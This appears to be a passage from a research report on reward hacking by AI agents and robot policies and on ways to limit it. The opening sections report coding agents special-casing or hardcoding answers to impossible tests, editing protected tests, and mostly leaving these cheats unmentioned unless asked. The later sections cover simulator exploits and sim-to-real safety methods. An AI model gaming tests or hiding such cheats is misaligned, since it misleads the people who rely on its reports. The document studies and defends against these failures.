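With only the specific rule in its prompt, Qwen stopped cheating in 13 runs, but in all of them it kept working, harmlessly, until it reached the 60-step limit. When Qwen could end the run by reporting a problem, it reported failure in 15 of 16 runs. The agents also set up a similar project with an obtainable package every time, so the measures didn't make them give up on tasks they could complete.

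A prompt that emphasizes success can make such a rule ineffective. Matter added the best combination of measures to an existing system called Repo2Run, and Qwen still cheated in 13 of 16 runs. After Matter replaced the system's prompt with one that put less emphasis on passing the tests, and removed a repeated reminder to pass them, Qwen reported the problem in all 16 runs.

Newer Anthropic models cheated less and did not hide their cheating when asked. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave Claude models programming tasks with tests that no correct solution could pass. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 21.7% of them, Opus 5.5 passed 2.8% and Haiku 5.5 passed 1.7%. Every pass came from special-casing, which means writing code that treats the faulty test as an exception.

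Half of the tasks had one test with a wrong expected answer, which the code could pass with a single special case. Sonnet passed 43% of those tasks. The other half had tests that contradicted each other, so one special case was not enough, and none of the models passed any of these tasks in 240 attempts. Blocking the easiest cheat therefore did not lead them to another that worked. The models could also have edited the tests, but no successful cheat relied on that.

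The agents apparently read the test, noticed the contradiction and wrote the exception, rather than cheating out of mounting frustration. Half of the cheats came by the fourth turn, and 16 of 55 came before the agent had run any tests. A longer series of failed tests did not make cheating more likely.

The models disclosed all 55 cheats when Ghosh asked for a final report, but without that request, Sonnet and Opus mentioned none of their 52 cheats. Disclosure can also depend on what the model considers cheating. When Liu and colleagues asked their trained model to judge its own plans, it identified only 37% of the loopholes as exploits.

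Adding one sentence to the prompt also greatly reduced cheating. On the same 60 tasks, Sonnet cheated 22 times without the sentence, 8 times when it said that an AI would review the session, and once when it said not to special-case the tests. Sonnet's success on tasks that could be solved without cheating did not fall. Results from an earlier benchmark, ImpossibleBench, suggest that instructions help less on complicated work. According to Matter's summary, telling GPT-5 to stop and report conflicting tests cut its cheating from 92% to 1% on simple tasks, but only from 66% to 54% on tasks involving whole software projects. Letting it ask for human help brought cheating on the larger tasks down to 9%.

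Zhang (2026), in *The Troy Moment*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash software projects with a real bug and a contradictory test that they were not allowed to change. Under ordinary conditions, none of them edited the test in 46 runs with various instructions and tools. Fable referred the problem to a human in all 13 of its runs with strict instructions but in none with less explicit ones, although it still left the test alone in those runs.

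These results differ less from Ghosh's than they seem to. Zhang counted only edits to protected tests, whereas all the cheating in Ghosh's study was in the solution code. Some of Zhang's conditions also had as few as two valid runs, which is too few to rule out occasional cheating.

Gomez tested directly whether closing one route pushes agents to another. Eight models worked on programming problems with faulty tests, some with a written policy against reward hacking, some with a tool for reporting defects, and some with both. There were 360 runs in each condition:

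| Condition | Runs with hardcoded answers | Runs with edited tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50 | 35 | 85 (23.6%) |
| Reporting tool | 32 | 22 | 54 (15.0%) |
| Policy | 12 | 23 | 35 (9.7%) |
| Both | 4 | 15 | 19 (5.3%) |

With both measures, the number of edited tests was less than half what it was with neither. Hardcoding fell further, so edited tests rose from 41% of the hacks to 79% without the agents switching from one exploit to the other. The share of problems solved correctly stayed at about half, so the agents were not avoiding hacks by abandoning the work.

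Results varied widely between models. With both measures in place, six of the eight models stopped hacking completely, and all the remaining cases came from two Gemini models. One of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash, hacked more often with either the policy or the tool alone than with neither. Gomez excluded six other models after screening because they hacked in fewer than 8% of runs, so the 23.6% figure applies to models that were already inclined to cheat.

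## Tests and limits that make the failure less harmful

Several coding agents stopped instead of cheating because they had a specific rule and a way to report failure. A robot's policy usually can't read a rule or report a faulty simulator, so engineers need other ways to make its failures less harmful. They can do this during training, through tests before deployment, and by limiting the machine while it runs.

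### Randomising the simulator

Domain randomisation works best when the simulator's error is an incorrect parameter value. According to *Physical AI*, walking policies trained entirely in randomised simulators, with learned models of the motors, now routinely work on real robots without further training.

Randomisation doesn't discourage an exploit that works in every training simulator. If a flaw in a shared contact solver makes a gait 10% faster, adding a hundred more simulators with the same solver leaves the average gain at 10%. SPOTA's stopping rule would also accept the gait, because the new simulators it tests on contain the same flaw.

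*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with a simulated race car that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or leaving its arena. All the training simulators left out the forces between the tyres and the ground, while the test simulator included them. When the researchers widened the range of a throttle setting from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, the policies still exceeded the safety limit in the test. The policies may not have been exploiting the absence of these forces, but they could not have learned about them from any throttle setting.

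A policy can exceed a safety limit even if every simulator is nearly right. As and colleagues prove this with an example in which an agent chooses between two actions, either of which may lead to a state that earns reward but is unsafe. The safety limit allows the agent to reach that state at most 55% of the time. In every simulator, the first action leads there 55% of the time and the second 50%, so training picks the first, which earns more and just meets the limit. In reality, both probabilities are five points higher, so only the second action would have met the limit.

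### A cost for states where simulators disagree

SPiDR, the method that As and colleagues propose, tries to leave a margin for such errors. It keeps harm separate from reward, as a cost c for each step, and looks for the policy with the highest return whose expected total cost C stays within a limit d:

maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d.

The simulator may underestimate C. As and colleagues prove that

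C_real(π) ≤ C_sim(π) + [ γL / (1 − γ) ] · E[ D(s, a) ].

Here D is the distance between the simulated and real next states, averaged over the states the policy visits in simulation. L measures how sharply the expected future cost can change between neighbouring states, and γ is the discount. When γ = 0.99, γ/(1 − γ) is 99, so small errors can matter a lot.

Nobody knows D before running the real machine, so SPiDR estimates it from disagreement. It gives several simulators with different parameters the same state and action, computes the variance v of the next states they predict, and adds that to the cost:

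c̃(s, a) = c(s, a) + λ v(s, a).

In tests, eight simulators were enough, and they added little to the training time. Li and colleagues also penalised disagreement between the heads of a learned simulator, but they subtracted it from the reward. Under SPiDR, disagreement uses up part of a fixed allowance, so the policy can take an uncertain step if it is cautious elsewhere.

When As and colleagues mapped the disagreement for a cart that swings a pole upright, it was generally larger for stronger pushes and peaked near the upright position, where the pole is unstable. Koos hypothesized that simulators model such dynamic movements badly. If so, the added penalty should steer the policy away from many exploits.

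SPiDR guarantees safety only if the added cost covers the true gap. As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the largest gap is at most

C₁v + C₂ε + √(C₃/n) + C₄/n,

where n is the number of simulators compared. The last two terms shrink as n grows, but C₂ε does not. The constant ε is an assumed limit on how far reality lies from the average of the simulators, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence is infinite if something happens in reality that the simulators treat as impossible. If a robot passes through a table leg in every simulator, no finite ε exists and the guarantee doesn't apply. The proof also assumes that the predictions always vary a little, because simulators that all predicted the same state would show no disagreement, however wrong they were. In their conference slides, As and colleagues call ensemble disagreement "a good heuristic", which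 is a fair description of SPiDR when these assumptions fail.

### SPiDR on two real machines

As and colleagues trained policies in simulation for a remote-controlled race car and a Unitree Go1 quadruped, then tested each policy five times on the car or ten times on the quadruped. On the car, the penalty for hitting an obstacle increased with speed. Policies trained with ordinary domain randomisation exceeded the penalty limit and often overshot the goal. The slower policies trained with SPiDR stayed within the limit and also earned more reward.

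The Go1 test counted the steps in which any joint was in the outermost quarter of its range, where the legs can collide with each other, and set a limit on that count. Policies trained with ordinary domain randomisation stayed within the limit in simulation but exceeded it on the robot. SPiDR's policies stayed within it in both and completed every trial without a fall. RAMU, a method designed for robustness but trained in a single simulator, followed its commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest.

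The hardware tests are good evidence that SPiDR preserves a safety margin, but weaker evidence that it prevents damage. The Go1 policies trained with ordinary randomisation lost about as much performance in reality as SPiDR's did, so their extra joint movement did not ruin their walking. The measured costs also don't show whether a policy had exploited a simulator error.

SPiDR also needs a suitable λ. As and colleagues recommend starting with a large value on the real machine and lowering it until the measured cost is close to the limit. The first run is safe only if the starting value is large enough, which depends on how well the engineers know their simulator's faults. Training with a stricter limit is simpler, but it did not work on the race car. Even with a training limit of zero, the real car exceeded its actual limit, because training failed to find a policy that met the stricter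 one.

The limit also applies to the average over many episodes. If each fall counts as 1 and the limit is 0.05, a policy that falls once in 20 episodes meets the limit. This may be reasonable for a toy car, but not for a humanoid in a crowd.

### Running the policy in a second simulator

Before deployment, engineers can run the frozen policy in a separately written physics engine, where a crash damages no hardware. If the policy's return depended on a bug in the first engine, that return should disappear in the second. This test is the reverse of the walk test, which runs a trusted policy in an untrusted simulator.

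*Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026) describes moving a drone policy from its training simulator to Gazebo, a simulator with more detailed physics, and adding PX4, the software that controlled the real drone's motors. Over 100 flights, the penalty for deviating from the commanded speed differed by only 13.2%. But the average deepest intrusion into the space around an obstacle rose from 0.1 to 18.8 millimetres, and the worst reached 97.1. Testing only speed tracking would have missed most of the change in safety.

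The paper suggests training with enlarged obstacles to allow for such differences. A margin of 10 centimetres would have been enough for every flight in the second simulator. The policy also flew a tenth of the same test cases on the real drone, and in those ten flights it never entered any obstacle's space. That is encouraging, but even if the true chance of an intrusion were 25% per flight, ten flights would pass without one about 6% of the time.

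A second simulator won't reveal an error that it shares with the first. Both may load the same file of building shapes, the same wrong motor data or the same reward code. The second simulator may also have errors of its own.

### False contacts in robot benchmarks

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, audited five sets of simulated robot tasks. In many failed runs, the policy had placed an object correctly and the simulator then flung it away. In one run, the policy LingBot-VA released a can inside a basket. The can's speed then jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second in one physics step, although the robot was not touching it. The can flew out and the benchmark recorded a failure.

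The researchers traced this to PhysX, a widely used physics engine. Its collision code treats very small triangles as if they had no area. In the benchmark's version, this applied to any triangle smaller than about 1.7 square centimetres, including parts of the basket's thin wall. PhysX then reported an overlap of about 2 centimetres between objects that were not touching, and removed all of it in one 4-millisecond step. Moving 21.5 millimetres in that time takes a speed of 5.4 metres per second.

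On the five tasks with thin-walled containers, 40 of LingBot-VA's 44 failures contained such an event, compared with 12 of 146 failures on the other 45 tasks. When Zhou and colleagues lowered the size threshold, the policy succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes instead of 89, and the false contacts disappeared.

These errors mostly cost the policy success, so they are not exploits. But the vibrating soft robots described by Lehman and colleagues gained speed from a similar push, and a policy that trained for reward in this version of PhysX might learn to trigger one. To compare engines directly, Zhou and colleagues placed the can in its basket in 300 positions, with no robot present:

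| Engine and setting | Cans thrown out | Exit speed (metres per second) |
|---|---|---|
| PhysX with the benchmark's settings | 91% | 8.77 |
| PhysX, separation speed capped at 1 metre per second | 65% | 1.36 |
| PhysX, separation speed capped at 0.1 metres per second | 0% | 0.14 |
| MuJoCo with its default settings | 5% | 0.56 |
| MuJoCo with faster separation of overlapping objects | 42% | 1.99 |

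Changing the contact settings mattered about as much as changing the engine. A careful test should therefore vary both, because the second engine's default settings may hide a problem or create one.

A lower score under new settings does not prove that a policy was using an exploit. When the separation speed was capped throughout new episodes, LingBot-VA's success rate on another basket task dropped from 87.5% to 50%, but the cap presumably also affected ordinary grasping and placing.

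A more precise method is to change one thing in a recorded run. SimuGuard, software from Zhou and colleagues, replays an episode exactly and changes one contact setting just before the suspicious event. They used it mainly to explain failures, but it could also reveal exploits in successful runs, because a reward that depended on a false contact would disappear when the contact was removed.

### The same policies on a real arm

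Tests on the real machine are the only ones that don't rely on a simulator's physics. In *SO-101 Bench*, Hickok (2026) ran five policies on a real SO-101, a small 3D-printed robot arm, and in a simulated copy. Four were neural networks that took camera images and written instructions as input, and the fifth was a language-model agent that wrote code. None had been trained on real data from the setup, and their parameters were the same in both tests.

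The five policies ranked in the same order in simulation as on the real arm, which would happen by luck once in 120 times. But the simulator overstated every policy's success rate, by 9 to 31 percentage points, so a policy that succeeded in 80% of simulated attempts might succeed in 49% to 71% of real ones. The sim-to-real correlation coefficient doesn't measure this overstatement either.

The four neural networks learned to copy human demonstrations recorded in the simulator. Their training on this benchmark did not reward them for finding simulator errors, so ordinary mismatch between the simulator and the real world probably explains most of the overstatement. A drop of this size is therefore weak evidence that a policy trained with reinforcement learning was exploiting its simulator.

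Success rates also don't distinguish harmless failures from harmful ones. In three of the four SO-101 tasks, an attempt counts as a failure whether the arm runs out of time or pushes another object more than an inch. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) warns that a policy can keep its success rate on hardware even as it exceeds force limits or its safety system intervenes too late. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends reporting safety and capability together, so that a system can't appear safe merely because it stops early. It also calls for repeated trials of rare, serious events. If a robot completes 300 runs without harm, the true rate of harm could still be about 1 in 100.

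### Testing a new policy on its predecessor's recordings

Testing a new policy on the real machine can cause the damage the test is meant to prevent. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) proposes a test in which the new policy never moves the machine. The method, Dejavu, uses recordings of real episodes run by an older policy, which must already operate safely.

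For each recorded step, the test calculates how much more likely the new policy was to take the recorded action:

ρ = π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s).

For each step, it multiplies together these ratios from the start of the episode up to that step, then multiplies the step's cost by the result. Actions that the new policy is more likely to take therefore count for more. The average of the weighted costs estimates what the new policy would cost on the real machine. Dejavu adds a margin for uncertainty and deploys the new policy only if the total is below the limit. Otherwise the old policy stays in use, so a rejected exploit causes no failure.

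Tangri and Calliess prove that the probability of ever deploying a policy whose expected cost exceeds the limit is at most α + α₀, over any number of updates. α covers mistakes in the tests, and α₀ covers the chance that the original policy was unsafe. In their experiments, α was 7.5% and α₀ was 2.5%, for a total of 10%. The guarantee holds no matter how inaccurate the simulator is, but a poor simulator tends to produce policies that need more real data to pass the tests or that never pass.

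The guarantee has four main conditions:

- The cost of a single step has a known maximum.
- The product of the ratios has a known maximum.
- Nobody trains or chooses the new policy using the recordings that will test it.
- The original policy is safe, or passes a test of its own.

The method also assumes that episodes are independent and that the machine's dynamics stay the same. A robot whose joints loosen with use would violate the second assumption.

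The second condition is the hardest to meet. If the new policy is 5% more likely to take every recorded action, the product of the probability ratios after 100 steps is 131. The new policy must therefore stay close to the old one, which allows gradual improvement but not a new gait.

Tangri and Calliess have tested Dejavu only in simulation, using a deliberately optimistic simulator for training and a second simulator in place of the real machine. On three tasks, with 20 training runs each, Dejavu met its guarantee and earned more reward than SPiDR, which also stayed safe. They point out that SPiDR's penalty needed tuning for each environment. A method that trained directly in the second simulator earned the most reward but often deployed policies that exceeded the limit.

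When no safe earlier policy exists, engineers can restrict where the new policy operates. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) describes a method that gradually enlarges a policy's operating region during training, then statistically verifies that the policy is safe there. Only policies that passed this check or a mathematical one were deployed on a real cart-pole and a real quadrotor, and a larger safe region proved essential for success on hardware. But if the verification uses the training simulator, a policy that relies on a bug in that simulator can still pass.

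### Limits and fallback controllers

Limits on a running robot can reduce the harm from an exploit that passes every test. A speed limit reduces the energy of a collision, whatever caused it. That energy grows with the square of speed, so halving the speed cuts it to a quarter. A torque limit caps how hard the robot pushes after contact. Neither limit restores the lost performance, but both can make the robot stop harmlessly when it would otherwise have caused harm.

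A limit that applies on the robot but was absent in training adds another difference between simulator and robot. A legged robot may need a burst of torque to recover from a stumble, and it falls if the limit prevents this. Engineers should therefore put the same limits in the simulator, as *Berkeley Humanoid* recommends for the motors' own operating limits.

A fallback controller can take over when the policy gets into trouble. The simple guard that Pham and colleagues added to their navigation agents took over when a robot kept pushing against a wall. *SafeLoop* (2026) describes a version for robot arms. One network estimates the current risk from camera images, and another determines whether the arm should return to an earlier safe position. In 25 attempts at each of three real tasks (folding cloth, stacking cups and putting a toy in a drawer), the system reduced hazards by about 78% without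 lowering the success rate.

After the arm returns, the original policy tries again and may choose a different movement because its actions are partly random. A policy that always responds the same way would probably repeat the mistake. A robot also can't return to an earlier position once it has dropped a glass or started to fall.

Designers can also train the fallback. *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (Hsu, Ren and colleagues, 2023) uses one policy to do the task and a second to keep the robot safe, with a supervisor that blocks unsafe actions while the robot explores. A fallback trained in the same faulty simulator may fail in the same situations as the task policy, which is a reason to prefer a simple hand-written controller where one will do.

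A small simulated experiment in *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (2026) suggests that errors in a safety system's model of motion can be more dangerous than errors in its distance estimates. A planner had to steer around a forbidden disc. When its estimates of the distance to the disc were noisy, or came from a network trained on only half the workspace, it detected hazards that weren't there and stopped short of the goal. When it measured distance perfectly but had the wrong speed in its model of motion, it planned a safe path and then clipped the disc. Similarly, a fallback that shares the physics errors of an exploited simulator can rate an unsafe path as safe.

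### Detecting that something is wrong

Some monitors slow or stop the robot when it reaches a state unlike those in the training data. This can help with ordinary mismatch between simulation and reality, but it may miss an exploit. A policy that learned to drive through table legs in simulation has reached those legs thousands of times, so the robot's position just before a real collision is well represented in the training data.

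The simulator predicts that the robot will move forward, but the real robot stays where it is. A monitor that compares predicted and measured movement should detect the mismatch within a few steps, although the collision will already have happened. This comparison detects the broken assumption directly, and it works even if the monitor uses the faulty simulator for its predictions.

The alarm threshold is hard to set. Suppose a monitor checks the robot 50 times a second and gives a false alarm once in 10,000 checks. It will then stop the robot about 18 times an hour. This is a nuisance for a wheeled robot, but for a humanoid the stops themselves can be hazardous. The humanoid stop policy described earlier failed from 3.6% of its simulated test states. If it failed equally often during ordinary work, 18 stops an hour would cause about two failed stops every three hours.

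### When cutting the power is safe

Cutting the power is the simplest fallback, since it needs no policy, prediction or camera. A slow wheeled robot on level ground rolls to a stop, and an industrial arm typically has brakes that lock when the power fails. But cutting the power doesn't always make the machine safe. A wheeled robot on a ramp needs brakes, an arm without brakes sags under its own weight, and a gripper may drop its load.

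A walking humanoid needs power to stay upright, as Ding and colleagues point out. Engineers should therefore cut the power only after its balance controller has brought it to a stable stance or lowered it to the floor.

### One missing table leg, from training to deployment

The delivery robot that learned to drive through table legs shows how these measures work together. Suppose the engineers train it in 1,000 simulators with different friction, weight and motor strength. They all load the same model of the building, in which table legs are visible but not solid. The shortcut works in every simulator, so this domain randomisation doesn't discourage it.

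SPiDR doesn't help much either. At 1 metre per second, every simulator moves the robot about 10 centimetres in a tenth of a second, and friction makes their predictions differ by, say, 2 millimetres. The real robot would not move at all. The gap between the predictions and reality is 0.1 in metres, but the variance of the predictions is only 0.000004, so λ would have to be 25,000 for the added penalty to match the gap. On a slippery floor where the predictions differ by 2 centimetres, the same λ would add a penalty of 10 at every step, and the robot would learn to avoid slippery floors.

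Before deployment, the engineers run the policy in a second physics engine. If they load the same building model, the simulated robot drives through the leg again and passes the test. If they build a new model from a scan of the room, the robot stops at the leg and its return falls from 1 to 0. They can then correct the original model and retrain the policy.

Dejavu could miss the problem if the engineers ignored its conditions. Suppose the choice of route is a single decision, and the old policy drives at the leg in one run out of 1,000 while the new one would do so in 90% of runs. The ratio for those recordings is 900. If the software caps it at 10, the test estimates a 1% chance of hitting the leg instead of 90%. The engineers could notice the error by averaging the capped ratios, which should average 1 if the cap has no effect but here average 0.11. Tangri and Calliess recommend this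 average as a check on the condition.

If the policy reaches the real robot anyway, the result depends on its speed and torque limits. A 20-kilogram robot that hits the table leg at 1 metre per second has 10 joules of energy, which may be enough to spill a drink. At 0.2 metres per second it has 0.4 joules. The robot would also cover only 12 metres a minute instead of 60, so the engineers might apply the lower speed limit only when a distance sensor detects furniture nearby. After the bump, a torque limit keeps the robot from shoving the table, and a monitor detects that the wheels are driving but the robot isn't moving. A hand-written controller then backs the robot away and takes it around the table, and the parcel arrives late. If the controller finds no way around, the robot switches off until someone collects it.

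A humanoid trained with the same building model would catch its foot on the table leg in mid-stride. A speed limit would soften the first impact but not the fall, and switching the robot off would make it fall. It is most likely to stop harmlessly if its balance controller has been trained on trips over solid objects. The faulty simulator could not have provided that training with this table.
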